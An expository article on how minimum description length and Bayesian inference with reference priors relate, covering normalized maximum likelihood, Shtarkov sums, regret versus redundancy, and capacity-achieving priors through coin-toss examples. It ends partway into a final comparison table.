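# How minimum description length and Bayesian inference with reference priors are related, and what they minimise in the worst case

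## What are description length, Bayesian mixtures and reference priors?

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a method of statistical inference that ranks competing explanations of a data set by how short a description of the data each one allows. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities, and updates it as data arrive. A reference prior is a standard prior derived from the statistical model by a fixed procedure, for use when a scientist's own opinions should not influence the result. MDL came from information theory and reference priors from Bayesian statistics, and their advocates disagree about what a probability is. But MDL and Bayesian inference with a reference prior both turn a set of candidate distributions into a single forecast for the data, and when data are plentiful the two forecasts are often nearly the same.

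Minimum description length and Bayesian inference are appealing partly because they protect against overfitting, which Grünwald (2007), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, describes as choosing an overly complex model that fits the observed data very well but predicts future data very badly. For example, suppose a coin with unknown probability of heads θ lands heads three times in three tosses. Maximum likelihood, the textbook method of estimation, picks the θ that makes the observed data most probable. Three heads have probability θ³, which is largest at θ = 1. This estimate gives tails on the next toss probability zero, even though a fair coin produces three heads in three tosses one time in eight.

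The fault here lies in using the best fit to three tosses as a forecast. Complexity is hardly to blame, since the coin has only one parameter. More flexible models make the problem worse. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of Markov chains, in which the probability of each outcome depends on the few outcomes before it. If the analyst leaves the number of earlier outcomes free, maximum likelihood typically selects a chain that depends on nearly all of them and gives the observed sequence probability one.

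### Codes as probabilities

MDL approaches the problem through data compression. A code assigns a string of zeros and ones to each possible data sequence. MDL uses prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where a codeword ends. With three possible messages a, b and c, the codewords 0, 10 and 11 will do. The Kraft inequality limits how short the codewords can be. If L(x) is the number of bits for message x, then

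Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1, summing over all messages x.

To see why, we can generate random bits by tossing a fair coin until they spell a codeword. A given codeword of length L appears with probability 2^(−L). No codeword begins another, so only one can appear in each run, and the probabilities add up to at most one. In the example, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

Every prefix code therefore defines a probability distribution, q(x) = 2^(−L(x)), where L(x) is the length in bits of the codeword for x. The probabilities may sum to less than one if the code leaves some strings unused. Conversely, for any distribution q there is a prefix code that uses −log₂ q(x) bits for x, rounded up to a whole number. The rounding adds at most one bit for the entire sequence, and MDL theorists ignore it. A code length is then the same as minus the logarithm of a probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat,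 about 1.44 bits.

In forecasting, code length is called log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what happened. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive outcomes, each given the earlier ones, so the log losses on the individual tosses add up to the code length of the whole sequence. Finding a short code is therefore the same goal as predicting each outcome well from the earlier ones, if predictions are scored by log loss.

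Ideally, a sender would encode each sequence with the value of θ that fits it best. The code length would then be minus the logarithm of the *hindsight fit*, the probability that the best-fitting parameter gives to the observed data. For three tosses, the hindsight fit is 1 for three heads and 1 for three tails. Each of the other six sequences has two outcomes of one kind and one of the other, so its hindsight fit is (2/3)² × (1/3) = 4/27. The eight values add up to 26/9, or about 2.89, but the Kraft inequality allows at most 1, so no code has these lengths. Grünwald shows that the sum exceeds 1 for any model that contains two different distributions. The scheme fails because the sender picks θ after seeing the data, and the receiver, who has not seen them, cannot tell which code to use for decoding.

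One remedy is to divide the maximum likelihood of each data sequence by the sum of the maximum likelihoods of all possible sequences. This gives the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution, which minimises the worst-case excess over the code length under the parameters that best fit the data in hindsight. Two older remedies need more explanation.

### Two-part codes and Bayesian mixtures

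In a two-part code the sender first transmits a parameter value and then the data, encoded with that value. After three tosses the best-fitting θ can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so encoding it takes log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. After n tosses it takes log(n + 1) nats. Grünwald notes that this is more precise than necessary. Values of θ closer together than about 1/√n describe n tosses almost equally well, and a grid with that spacing reduces the length of the first part to ½ log n plus a constant.

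Two-part codes have two weaknesses. First, they waste strings. Nobody will ever send "θ = 2/3, then three heads", because θ = 1 gives a shorter message, and the probabilities attached to the three-toss code add up to only 0.72. Second, they don't specify the code for the parameter, and a hypothesis that is short to state under one code may be long under another. Early users often chose whatever code looked reasonable, and Grünwald considers the lack of a principle for this choice the main defect of what the tutorial calls "crude" MDL.

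The Bayesian mixture avoids the waste. Start from a *model*, meaning a set of probability distributions for the data indexed by a parameter. For the coin, a sequence with h heads and t tails has probability

p(x | θ) = θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ.

Average these probabilities with a prior density w(θ):

m(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) w(θ) dθ.

This average is a proper distribution over sequences, so it has a corresponding code. If the prior is restricted to a finite grid of values, the integral becomes a sum of non-negative terms, which is at least as large as its largest term. The mixture code is therefore never longer, on any sequence, than the two-part code with the same weights on the same grid.

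*Minimum description length revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2020) points out that a mixture of coins is not a coin. Under the mixture the tosses are not independent, since each head is evidence for a larger θ and so makes further heads more probable. The probability of the next outcome is the mixture probability of the past tosses followed by that outcome, divided by the mixture probability of the past tosses. With the uniform prior, w(θ) = 1, three heads in a row have probability ∫ θ³ dθ = 1/4 and four have probability 1/5, so after three heads the probability of another is 4/5. In general, the probability of a head after n tosses is (heads + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession and is never exactly 0 or 1.

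### Fisher information and Jeffreys' prior

The uniform prior is less neutral than it looks because it depends on the scale chosen for the parameter. A prior that is flat in θ is not flat in the odds θ/(1 − θ), and nothing about coins determines which scale should have the flat prior. Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, warns that "flat" priors often hide unwarranted assumptions strong enough to dominate an analysis. A better prior would depend on the distributions themselves, not on how they are parameterised.

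For that one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler divergence

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

is the expected extra log loss of predicting with q when the data come from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. For one toss of a coin with true probability θ and predicted probability φ it equals

θ log(θ/φ) + (1 − θ) log[(1 − θ)/(1 − φ)].

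Predicting 0.8 for a fair coin adds 0.223 nats per toss to the expected loss. Predicting 0.5 for a coin whose true θ is 0.8 adds 0.193, so the divergence is not symmetric. Predicting 1 for a fair coin makes the expected loss infinite, which is the same problem as in the three-heads example.

Fisher information measures how sharply the data distribution changes as the parameter changes. Formally it is the expected value of minus the second derivative of log p(x | θ) with respect to θ. For one toss that second derivative, with its sign reversed, is 1/θ² if the coin lands heads and 1/(1 − θ)² if it lands tails. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

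I(θ) = 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1/[θ(1 − θ)].

The Fisher information for a coin with heads probability θ is I(θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)). Grünwald's tutorial gives it as θ(1 − θ), which is a slip. A small step δ in θ produces a divergence of about ½ I(θ)δ², and the information is 4 at θ = 1/2 but about 101 at θ = 0.01. Moving from 0.01 to 0.02 creates roughly sixteen times the divergence of moving from 0.50 to 0.51, so coins that land heads 1% and 2% of the time are easier to tell apart than coins that land heads 50% and 51% of the time.

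Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information or, with several parameters, to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. It spreads its weight evenly over distributions as the data can distinguish them, and it describes the same state of opinion whether the analyst works with θ, the odds or any other smooth relabelling. For the coin the square root integrates to π, so the density is

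w(θ) = 1/[π√(θ(1 − θ))],

the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. It is lowest at θ = 1/2 and rises without limit towards 0 and 1.

The mixture with this prior predicts heads with probability (heads + 1/2)/(n + 1), as though the record contained an extra half a head and half a tail. Information theorists call this the Krichevsky–Trofimov predictor. After three heads, it gives a fourth head probability 7/8, so a tail would take log 8 ≈ 2.08 nats to encode instead of infinitely many. Grünwald and Roos add that such a simple, exact match between a smoothed maximum likelihood estimate and a Bayesian prediction is special to coins and many-sided dice.

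### Regret and redundancy

There are two ways to say how much worse a predictor q does than it might have done, and they are easy to confuse.

The *regret* of q on a data sequence x is its log loss minus the log loss of the hindsight fit:

regret(q, x) = log [max over θ of p(x | θ)] − log q(x).

The *redundancy* of q at a parameter value θ is its expected log loss minus that of the true distribution, when θ is the truth:

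redundancy(q, θ) = D(p(· | θ)‖q).

Regret is a function of the data. To compute it nobody has to suppose that the coin has a fixed probability of heads, or that any distribution produced the tosses at all. Redundancy is a function of the true parameter. It averages over all the sequences that parameter might produce, and it presupposes that the truth lies in the model. The worst regret is accordingly a maximum over data sequences, the worst redundancy a maximum over parameters. Both figures are easy to work out for three tosses, here in nats:

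| Predictor | Regret on three heads | Regret on two heads and a tail | Redundancy, fair coin | Redundancy, two-headed coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part code | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.74 | 1.39 |
| Mixture, uniform prior | 1.39 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 1.39 |
| Mixture, Jeffreys' prior | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 1.16 |

Jeffreys' prior gives up some performance on balanced sequences and fair coins but gains at the extremes, where the other two do worst. The first and last columns agree because a two-headed coin can produce only one sequence, and the true parameter fits that sequence best. Elsewhere, the best-fitting parameter is a harder standard than the true one, since no parameter gives the observed data a higher probability. A predictor's worst redundancy therefore can't exceed its worst regret.

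The literature does not consistently distinguish the terms "redundancy" and "regret". Bondaschi and Gastpar (2026) call redundancy "average regret" in *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*, and Takeuchi and Barron (2024) call it "expected regret" in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*.

### Two lines of work

Jorma Rissanen, the founder of MDL, observed in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978) that the number of digits needed to write down a time series depends on the model assumed for it. He proposed to estimate both the model's structure and its numerical parameters by making that number small. The method used two-part codes. It was inspired by Kolmogorov's theory of the shortest computer program that prints a sequence and by Akaike's criterion for model selection. Chris Wallace had been developing a close relative, minimum message length,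 since 1968. Mixture codes and sequential predictive codes entered MDL during the 1980s. In coding theory, Shtar'kov (1987), in *Universal Sequential Coding of Single Messages*, proposed a code whose excess length has the same bound for every message. According to Grünwald's tutorial, nobody connected that code with MDL until 1996, when Rissanen made NML the basis of the theory. Rissanen held throughout that inference should aim to explain the data well, not to discover a "true" distribution behind them, a view that suits regret far better than redundancy.

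Bayesian work began earlier, with Bayes and Laplace, who used uniform priors. The weak justification for these priors helped turn statisticians against Bayesian methods in the first half of the twentieth century. Harold Jeffreys published the invariant prior in 1946, and José Bernardo credits that work with a strong revival, which Dennis Lindley's 1965 textbook and several others continued. During the 1970s it became clear that no single "noninformative" prior could serve every question about a model with several parameters. In response, Bernardo proposed the reference prior in 1979, which maximises the information that repeated data are expected to supply about the quantity of interest. He presents it as a consensus standard for scientific communication, not a description of anyone's beliefs. He borrows a comparison with jurors, whom the court picks for having no connection with the case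 so that the testimony will outweigh their prior ideas. For the coin, the reference prior is Jeffreys' prior.

The proposed link between the two approaches is *minimax* prediction, which makes the worst case as good as possible. NML minimises the worst-case regret over data sequences. A prior that maximises expected information minimises the worst-case redundancy over true parameters, a problem that information theorists had already studied for its own sake. *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026) traces that problem to Davisson in 1973 and a general theorem to Haussler in 1997. In *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998) report that normalized, mixture and predictive codes all reach the same optimal length, up to terms that vanish as data accumulate. Takeuchi and Barron are more guarded, writing that it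 "should come as a surprise" for the worst-case problem to behave like the average-case one. They find smooth models for which no mixture over the model's own distributions attains the minimax regret, even in the limit.

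## What does normalized maximum likelihood minimise?

To state precisely what normalized maximum likelihood (NML) achieves, fix the *horizon* n, the total number of observations, and write m(x) for the hindsight fit of a sequence x of that length. The *Shtarkov sum* is the total of the hindsight fits over all possible sequences,

C = Σ m(x),

and NML gives x the probability q\*(x) = m(x)/C.

### Shtarkov's theorem

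If C is finite, then NML has a smaller worst-case regret than any other distribution, and this minimax regret is log C.

The regret of a predictor q on x is log[m(x)/q(x)]. For NML, m(x) cancels and leaves log C, so the regret is the same on every sequence. Any other distribution q must give at least one sequence z less probability than NML does, because the probabilities of both add up to one. The regret of q on z is therefore greater than log C, so its worst-case regret is greater than NML's. Grünwald notes that the argument also covers codes that leave some strings unused, whose probabilities add up to less than one.

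For two coin tosses, the best-fitting θ is 1 for HH and 0 for TT, which gives each of these sequences probability 1. For HT and TH, the best-fitting θ is 1/2, which gives each probability 1/4. The Shtarkov sum is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 2.5, and the minimax regret is log 2.5 ≈ 0.916 nats.

| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight fit | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| NML probability | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
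| Regret of NML | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Regret of mixture, Jeffreys' prior | 0.981 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.981 |
| Regret of mixture, uniform prior | 1.099 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 1.099 |
| Regret of a fair coin | 1.386 | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |

NML has the same regret on every sequence, but its loss varies. Its loss is 0.916 nats on HH and 2.303 on HT, compared with 0 and 1.386 for the coin that best fits each sequence. The other three predictors have lower regret than NML on the mixed sequences and higher regret on HH and TT, their worst cases.

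With a horizon of two tosses, NML gives heads probability 1/2 on the first toss and, after a head, 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 on the second. The Jeffreys mixture would give 0.75 and the uniform mixture 0.67. With a horizon of three, where the Shtarkov sum is 26/9, NML gives HHH probability 27/78 and HHT 4/78, so the first two tosses are both heads with probability 31/78. The probability of a second head after the first is then 31/39, or about 0.795. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (Barron, Roos and Watanabe, 2014) reports that most models have this slight dependence on the horizon. A forecaster who doesn't know when the data will stop therefore can't use NML as it stands.

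### Minimax and maximin regret

In the minimax problem the forecaster commits to a distribution first, and an opponent who knows it picks the worst sequence. One might expect the forecaster to do better by moving second. If the opponent commits to a single sequence, the forecaster can give it probability one and has no regret at all. So the opponent has to randomise, and draws the sequence from some distribution r, which the forecaster knows. The forecaster's expected regret is

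Σ r(x) log[m(x)/q(x)] = log C − D(r‖q\*) + D(r‖q),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. (To check this, write m(x) as C q\*(x), then multiply and divide by r(x) inside the logarithm.) The forecaster's best reply is q = r, which makes the last term zero. Knowing this, the opponent does best with r = q\*, which makes the middle term zero too. That leaves log C, so the maximin regret equals the minimax regret, and moving second is worth nothing to the forecaster.

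With two coin tosses, an opponent who draws HH or TT with probability 1/2 each guarantees an expected regret of only log 2 ≈ 0.693. Drawing all four sequences with equal probability guarantees the same amount. Only drawing them with the NML probabilities guarantees 0.916.

Myung, Navarro and Pitt (2006), in *Model Selection by Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, describe a related problem that Rissanen posed in 2001. The forecaster again moves first, but the opponent replies with a "worst enemy" distribution and the score is expected regret. The solution is still NML, because an average of regrets can't exceed the largest of them. The opponent's distribution need not belong to the model. For two tosses, the hardest distribution is outside the model because it gives HH and TT probability 0.4 each, while a coin that produces HH with probability 0.4 has θ ≈ 0.63 and produces TT with probability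 0.14.

### What parametric complexity measures

The minimax regret log C is also called the *parametric complexity* of the model. It depends on the model and the horizon but not on the observed data, and MDL uses it to penalise flexibility when comparing models.

The Shtarkov sum is the number of possible sequences times their average hindsight fit. For two tosses, there are four sequences with an average fit of 0.625, so the sum is 2.5. This average is the fit expected on pure noise, where all sequences are equally likely. So for a given horizon and set of possible sequences, one model is more complex than another exactly when its best-fitting member fits noise better on average. Myung and colleagues make the same point about experiments, where a model that fits almost every data pattern very well is far more complex than one that fits a few patterns well and the rest badly.

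A model with a single distribution has the lowest complexity, zero, because its hindsight fits are ordinary probabilities and so C = 1. Complexity is highest for a model that can give any sequence probability one. Every hindsight fit is then 1, the largest possible value, and C is the number of sequences. NML for such a model gives all sequences the same probability, so past outcomes don't help the forecaster predict the next one. With K possible outcomes for each of n observations, the maximum complexity is n log K, as Roos points out in *Monte Carlo Estimation of Minimax Regret*. Roos estimated the complexity of Markov chains on four symbols and found that it levels off as the chains get longer memories, although the number of parameters keeps multiplying.

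The number of parameters is an imperfect guide to complexity in small models too. Suppose a coin's θ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The model still has one parameter, but the hindsight fits of HH and TT drop from 1 to 0.36. This lowers the Shtarkov sum to 1.22 and the complexity from 0.916 to 0.199.

### Counting distinguishable distributions

The Shtarkov sum also has a reading as a count. Grünwald derives it for a model with a finite number M of distributions. Sort the sequences into groups according to which distribution fits them best, breaking ties arbitrarily. Within a group, the hindsight fits are just the probabilities under that group's distribution. Their total is the probability that data from this distribution are best fitted by the distribution that produced them. Adding up the groups gives

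C = M − Σ P(another distribution fits best | distribution j is true), summing over j.

The Shtarkov sum is thus the number of distributions, minus the probabilities of mistaking each of them for another.

If a model contains only two coins, θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.6, they are hard to tell apart after two tosses. The wrong coin has the higher likelihood with probability 0.25 if θ = 0.5 (on HH) and 0.64 if θ = 0.6 (on any other result), so C = 2 − 0.89 = 1.11. C rises to about 1.69 with 100 tosses and 1.999 with 1,000, when the right coin almost always has the higher likelihood. Grünwald uses the same fact to defend the two-part code in this setting. With equal weights on M distributions, the code's regret is log M, and NML's regret, log C, approaches that value as independent observations accumulate.

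The formula still applies to the full coin model, although it contains infinitely many distributions. The best-fitting θ after n tosses is always one of the n + 1 values 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, so dropping all other coins doesn't change the best fit to any data. For two tosses, the three remaining coins have θ = 0, 1/2 and 1. The outer two always produce data that they themselves fit best, but the fair coin produces HH or TT half the time, and one of the outer coins then fits better. So C = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. With ten tosses there are eleven coins, and Myung and colleagues give the sum as 4.66. In this sense, the number of coins that ten tosses can distinguish is between four and five. For models in general, the count needs a large-sample approximation, in which Fisher information measures how closely distinguishable distributions can be packed.

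### What the theorem assumes

Besides the model itself, the theorem requires a set of possible sequences, a horizon and log loss. We have seen that changing the horizon changes the forecasts. Log loss makes regret the logarithm of m(x)/q(x), so dividing m(x) by a constant gives every sequence the same regret. Under squared error, for example, the same division would not equalise regret. The set of sequences must be small enough, or the model restricted enough, for the sum to converge. It always converges when each observation has finitely many possible values, but for some models of counts or measurements it is infinite, and then so is the minimax regret.

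Like regret, the theorem involves no true distribution, and it also needs no prior. Kontkanen (2009), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for MDL-Optimal Density Estimation and Data Clustering*, considers the lack of a prior the most important difference between MDL and Bayesian inference. Mononen (2009) notes in *Computing the Stochastic Complexity of Simple Probabilistic Graphical Models* that a standard Bayesian score for choosing among networks of variables has a prior with an adjustable setting that heavily affects the results, whereas NML has nothing to tune. This holds once the model is fixed, but choosing the model can still involve judgement. Restricting θ to between 0.4 and 0.6 lowers the NML probability of HH from 0.4 to 0.295, much as a prior concentrated near 1/2 would lower the probability of HH under a Bayesian mixture.

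A guarantee that holds for every sequence is also useful to statisticians who assume a true parameter. If θ is true, the expected value of q\*(x)/p(x | θ) is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the ratio reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. Since q\*(x) = m(x)/C, the likelihood of the true θ is more than 1/(20C) of the maximum likelihood with probability at least 95%. For ten tosses, 20C is about 93. After ten heads in a row, only values of θ above 0.635 meet this condition. The exact one-sided 95% bound is 0.741, so the bound from the general argument is looser. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* (Clerico, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) develops this kind of reasoning for a family of models that includes linear and logistic regression.

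### Computing the Shtarkov sum

The definition of C calls for a sum over every possible sequence. For 100 coin tosses that is 2¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 10³⁰. The order of the tosses does not affect the hindsight fit, however, so we can group sequences by their number of heads h:

C = Σ (n choose h) (h/n)ʰ ((n − h)/n)ⁿ⁻ʰ, for h from 0 to n, with 0⁰ = 1.

This sum has only n + 1 terms. Grouping helps less when each observation has more possible values. 100 rolls of a six-sided die with unknown probabilities can still produce 96,560,646 different sets of counts.

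Kontkanen and Petri Myllymäki found a much faster method in 2007. Write C(K, n) for the Shtarkov sum of n independent observations with K possible outcomes and unknown probabilities (the multinomial model). Then

C(K + 2, n) = C(K + 1, n) + (n/K) C(K, n).

With a single possible outcome there is only one sequence, so C(1, n) = 1, and C(2, n) is the coin's sum. For n = 2 these are 1 and 2.5, so the recurrence gives C(3, 2) = 2.5 + (2/1) × 1 = 4.5. Summing over the sequences directly gives the same value. Three outcomes allow nine sequences of length two. Three repeat an outcome and have hindsight fit 1, and the other six have hindsight fit 1/4, so the sum is 3 + 6/4 = 4.5.

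For the 100 die rolls, we start with the coin's sum for n = 100, which is 13.21, and apply the recurrence four times. This gives 113.21, 773.7, 4,547 and about 23,890. The natural logarithm of the last sum is the complexity, 10.08 nats. The number of steps grows in proportion to n + K. According to Kontkanen, the first workable algorithm took time proportional to n², and a later one that took time proportional to n log n was prone to severe numerical errors.

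The coin's sum can itself be shortened. Mononen and Myllymäki, in *Computing the Multinomial Stochastic Complexity in Sub-Linear Time*, use the form

C(2, n) = 1 + n/n + n(n − 1)/n² + n(n − 1)(n − 2)/n³ + …

The terms of this sum are the probabilities that 0, 1, 2, 3, … people all have different birthdays in a year of n days. The sum is therefore the expected number of people one has to ask, one after another, until two share a birthday. It is 2.5 for n = 2 and 24.6 for n = 365. The later terms are tiny, so for a million tosses the first 5,600 or so give seven-digit precision.

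Few models are this convenient. Mononen lists fast exact methods for the multinomial model and some simple networks of discrete variables, and for other models offers sampling or large-sample approximations. The large-sample approximations can be poor when data are few. Forecasting one observation at a time with NML is even harder. Barron and his co-authors explain that each forecast requires NML's total probability for all continuations of the data so far, which can mean summing Kⁿ⁻¹ terms. A Bayesian mixture avoids this sum because it forecasts by averaging the model's predictions over the posterior distribution of the parameter.

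Roos estimates C by sampling from a mixture. If a sequence x is drawn from any distribution q that gives every sequence some probability, the expected value of m(x)/q(x) is C, so the average of this ratio over many draws estimates C. The logarithm of the ratio is the regret of q on x, so the closer q comes to having equal regret on every sequence, the fewer draws are needed. NML has exactly equal regret, so one draw from it would be enough, but sampling from NML is usually as hard as computing C. Roos drew sequences of 15,625 symbols from a mixture of Markov chains built on the Krichevsky–Trofimov predictor. For chains with a memory of five symbols, thirty estimates of log C, each from a single sequence, all fell between about 3,780 and 3,920 nats, which was close enough to tell chains of different memory lengths apart.

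## What does a capacity-achieving prior minimise?

Regret compares a predictor with the parameter that fits best in hindsight. A statistician who believes that a coin with some fixed θ produces the tosses may prefer to compare the predictor with that coin, and to look for the predictor with the smallest worst-case redundancy over θ. That predictor is a Bayesian mixture whose prior maximises the expected information the data provide about θ.

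The *capacity* is the largest amount of information about θ that the data can supply under any prior. The term comes from communication engineering, where it means the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages. Here θ corresponds to the message and the data to the channel's output. According to the redundancy-capacity theorem, the minimax redundancy equals the capacity, and the mixture with the capacity-achieving prior attains it. *Hierarchical Universal Coding* credits the information theorist Robert Gallager with the first proof, which Gallager left unpublished. Davisson and Leon-Garcia published a proof in 1980, and Ryabko pointed to another derivation in *Comments on "A source matching approach to finding minimax codes"* (1981).

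### The best predictor for a fixed prior

Suppose first that an opponent draws θ from a prior w, and that the forecaster knows w but not θ. Write b(x) = ∫ p(x | θ) w(θ) dθ for the Bayesian mixture. The average redundancy of any predictor q is then

∫ w(θ) D(p(· | θ)‖q) dθ = ∫ w(θ) D(p(· | θ)‖b) dθ + D(b‖q).

This follows from multiplying and dividing by b(x) inside the logarithm on the left, which splits the logarithm into two parts. The second part, log[b(x)/q(x)], does not involve θ, so averaging p(x | θ) over the prior gives it the weight b(x). The last term of the identity is never negative, and it is zero only if q = b. In *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions*, Haussler and Opper (1996) use this identity to show that the mixture is the best predictor for a given prior.

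What remains is the average redundancy of the mixture itself,

R(w) = ∫ w(θ) D(p(· | θ)‖b) dθ,

which is the mutual information between the parameter and the data. By Bayes' theorem, p(x | θ)/b(x) equals the posterior density of θ divided by its prior density. So R(w) is also the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. Clarke and Ghosal (2010), in *Reference priors for exponential families with increasing dimension*, trace the wide use of this quantity in statistics to Dennis Lindley, who adopted it in 1956 as a measure of the information in an experiment. What a forecaster expects to lose by not knowing θ is therefore exactly what an observer expects to learn about θ.

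For two tosses, R(w) is 0.330 nats with the uniform prior and 0.483 nats with Jeffreys' prior. It is zero for a prior that puts all its probability on one value of θ, because the data then provide no information about θ.

### Exchanging the minimum and the maximum

A worst case is at least as large as any average. For every predictor q and every prior w,

worst redundancy of q ≥ average redundancy of q under w ≥ R(w).

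Let R\* be the capacity, the largest value of R(w). No predictor can have a worst redundancy below R\*. A prior w that falls short of the maximum still gives a lower bound, R(w). For Jeffreys' prior and two tosses, R(w) is 0.483, so no predictor of two tosses can have a worst redundancy below 0.483.

It remains to find a predictor that does as well as R\*. Take a prior w\* that attains the capacity, with mixture b\*, and move a small fraction ε of its weight to a single value θ. The new mixture is c = (1 − ε)b\* + ε p(· | θ), and the new mutual information is

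(1 − ε)[R\* + D(b\*‖c)] + ε D(p(· | θ)‖c).

By the identity above, the square bracket is the average redundancy of c under w\*, which is at least R\*. The whole expression can't exceed R\*, because w\* attains the maximum, so D(p(· | θ)‖c) must be at most R\*. As ε shrinks to zero, c approaches b\*, so D(p(· | θ)‖b\*) ≤ R\*. Since θ was arbitrary, the worst redundancy of b\* is at most R\*, and b\* is minimax.

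The predictor b\* is also the only minimax predictor. Any other q has average redundancy R\* + D(b\*‖q) under w\*, so its worst redundancy is higher than R\*. Statisticians call w\* the *least favourable* prior, since an opponent who had to move first and reveal the prior would pick it. As with regret, the order of moves does not change the value of the game.

This proof assumes that some prior attains the maximum, which need not be true. For example, if the model leaves out the coins with θ = 0 and θ = 1, the capacity of a single toss is still log 2 ≈ 0.693. Equal weights on 0.001 and 0.999 give 0.685, and values closer to 0 and 1 give more, but no prior reaches log 2.

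Haussler (1996) proves in *A General Minimax Result for Relative Entropy* that the minimax and maximin values are always equal, though both may be infinite, and that there is always a minimax predictor that is either a mixture or a limit of mixtures. Gallager, Davisson and Leon-Garcia had assumed finitely many possible observations, but Haussler's result also covers infinite data spaces, such as those of measurements.

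Haussler begins with finitely many parameter values, so each predictor corresponds to a list of redundancies, one for each value. A flat surface separates the lists that predictors can achieve from the lists that beat the minimax value everywhere. The coefficients of this surface, scaled to add up to one, form the least favourable prior. For an infinite model, the proof depends on whether a single compact set (in ordinary space, a closed and bounded one) can hold nearly all the probability under every distribution in the model. If so, a compactness argument reduces the problem to finite subsets of the model. If not, infinitely many distributions in the model each put at least some fixed positive probability on a separate region. A prior spread over enough of them makes the mutual information as large as one likes, so the maximum mutual information and the minimax redundancy are both infinite.

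### Optimality conditions and exact priors for the coin

The proof also supplies a test for whether a prior is optimal. Under w\*, the redundancies of b\* average R\*, and none of them exceeds R\*. Therefore:

- at every θ in the support of the prior, the redundancy equals the capacity;
- at every other θ, the redundancy is no larger than the capacity.

Conversely, any prior whose mixture satisfies both conditions for some number R is capacity-achieving, because the capacity lies between the prior's mutual information and its mixture's worst redundancy, and both equal R. Favano, Baniasadi and colleagues (2026) use these conditions for the coin in *The Binomial Channel* and prove that exactly one prior satisfies them for each number of tosses.

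With one toss, the optimal prior puts weight 1/2 on each of θ = 0 and θ = 1. The mixture gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each, so the redundancy is log 2 for the two-headed and two-tailed coins and lower for every other coin. Under this prior the toss yields exactly one bit, because its outcome reveals which of the two coins was tossed (Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues, 2018, *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*).

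For two tosses, one candidate is a symmetric prior on heads probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1. Let A and B be the mixture probabilities of HH and HT, so that 2A + 2B = 1. The redundancy is −log A for the two-headed coin and ½ log[1/(4A)] + ½ log[1/(4B)] for the fair coin. Setting the two equal gives A = 16B, and hence B = 1/34 and A = 16/34. Only the fair coin can produce HT, with probability 1/4, so its prior weight is 4/34 = 2/17. The other two coins share the rest equally. The same method works for three tosses, and A is again 16 times B.

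| Tosses | Weight on θ = 0 | Weight on θ = 1/2 | Weight on θ = 1 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | log 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| 2 | 15/34 | 2/17 | 15/34 | log(17/8) ≈ 0.754 |
| 3 | 15/38 | 4/19 | 15/38 | log(19/8) ≈ 0.865 |

We still have to check the second condition. For n = 2 and n = 3, the redundancy at θ works out as

R\* − n[h(θ) − 4 log 2 · θ(1 − θ)], with h(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ).

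The bracket is zero at θ = 0, 1/2 and 1 and positive everywhere else, so the redundancy never exceeds the capacity. With two tosses, the redundancy falls to about 0.603 near θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.9. Mattingly and colleagues find that as n grows, weight moves from the ends to more and more interior points.

The three coins in the two-toss prior have the same total redundancy, but it is divided differently between the tosses. The mixture gives heads probability 1/2 on the first toss and, after a head, 16/17 on the second. If the coin is two-headed, the forecaster loses 0.693 nats on the first toss and 0.061 on the second. If it is fair, the forecaster loses nothing on the first toss and 0.754 nats on the second, because the mixture gives a repeat of the first result probability 16/17 when the true probability is 1/2.

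The minimax requirement determines the forecast but not the prior, because different priors can produce the same forecasts. Determining the prior also requires maximising the mutual information. For example, the Beta(1/15, 1/15) prior, whose density is positive at every θ strictly between 0 and 1, gives HH probability 8/17 and HT probability 1/34, as the three-point prior does. Its mixture for two tosses is therefore also minimax. But the Beta prior is not capacity-achieving, because it puts some weight where the redundancy is below the capacity, so its mutual information is only 0.726.

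Guarding against the worst case might be too pessimistic if that case is a rare exception. A 1995 theorem by Merhav and Feder, which Haussler mentions, partly answers this concern. It shows that the minimax redundancy is nearly a lower bound on any forecaster's redundancy for most parameter values, if "most" means most of the weight of a least favourable prior. In the two-toss case, a forecaster who always assumes a fair coin has zero redundancy when θ = 1/2, but that value has only 12% of the prior weight. On the remaining 88%, the forecaster's redundancy is 1.386. An analyst who finds two-headed coins implausible would give them less weight than this prior does.

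### Two worst cases compared

NML and the capacity-achieving mixture are the same for a single toss, since both give heads and tails probability 1/2 each, but they differ for two tosses.

| Predictor for two tosses | P(HH) | P(HT) | Worst regret | Worst redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
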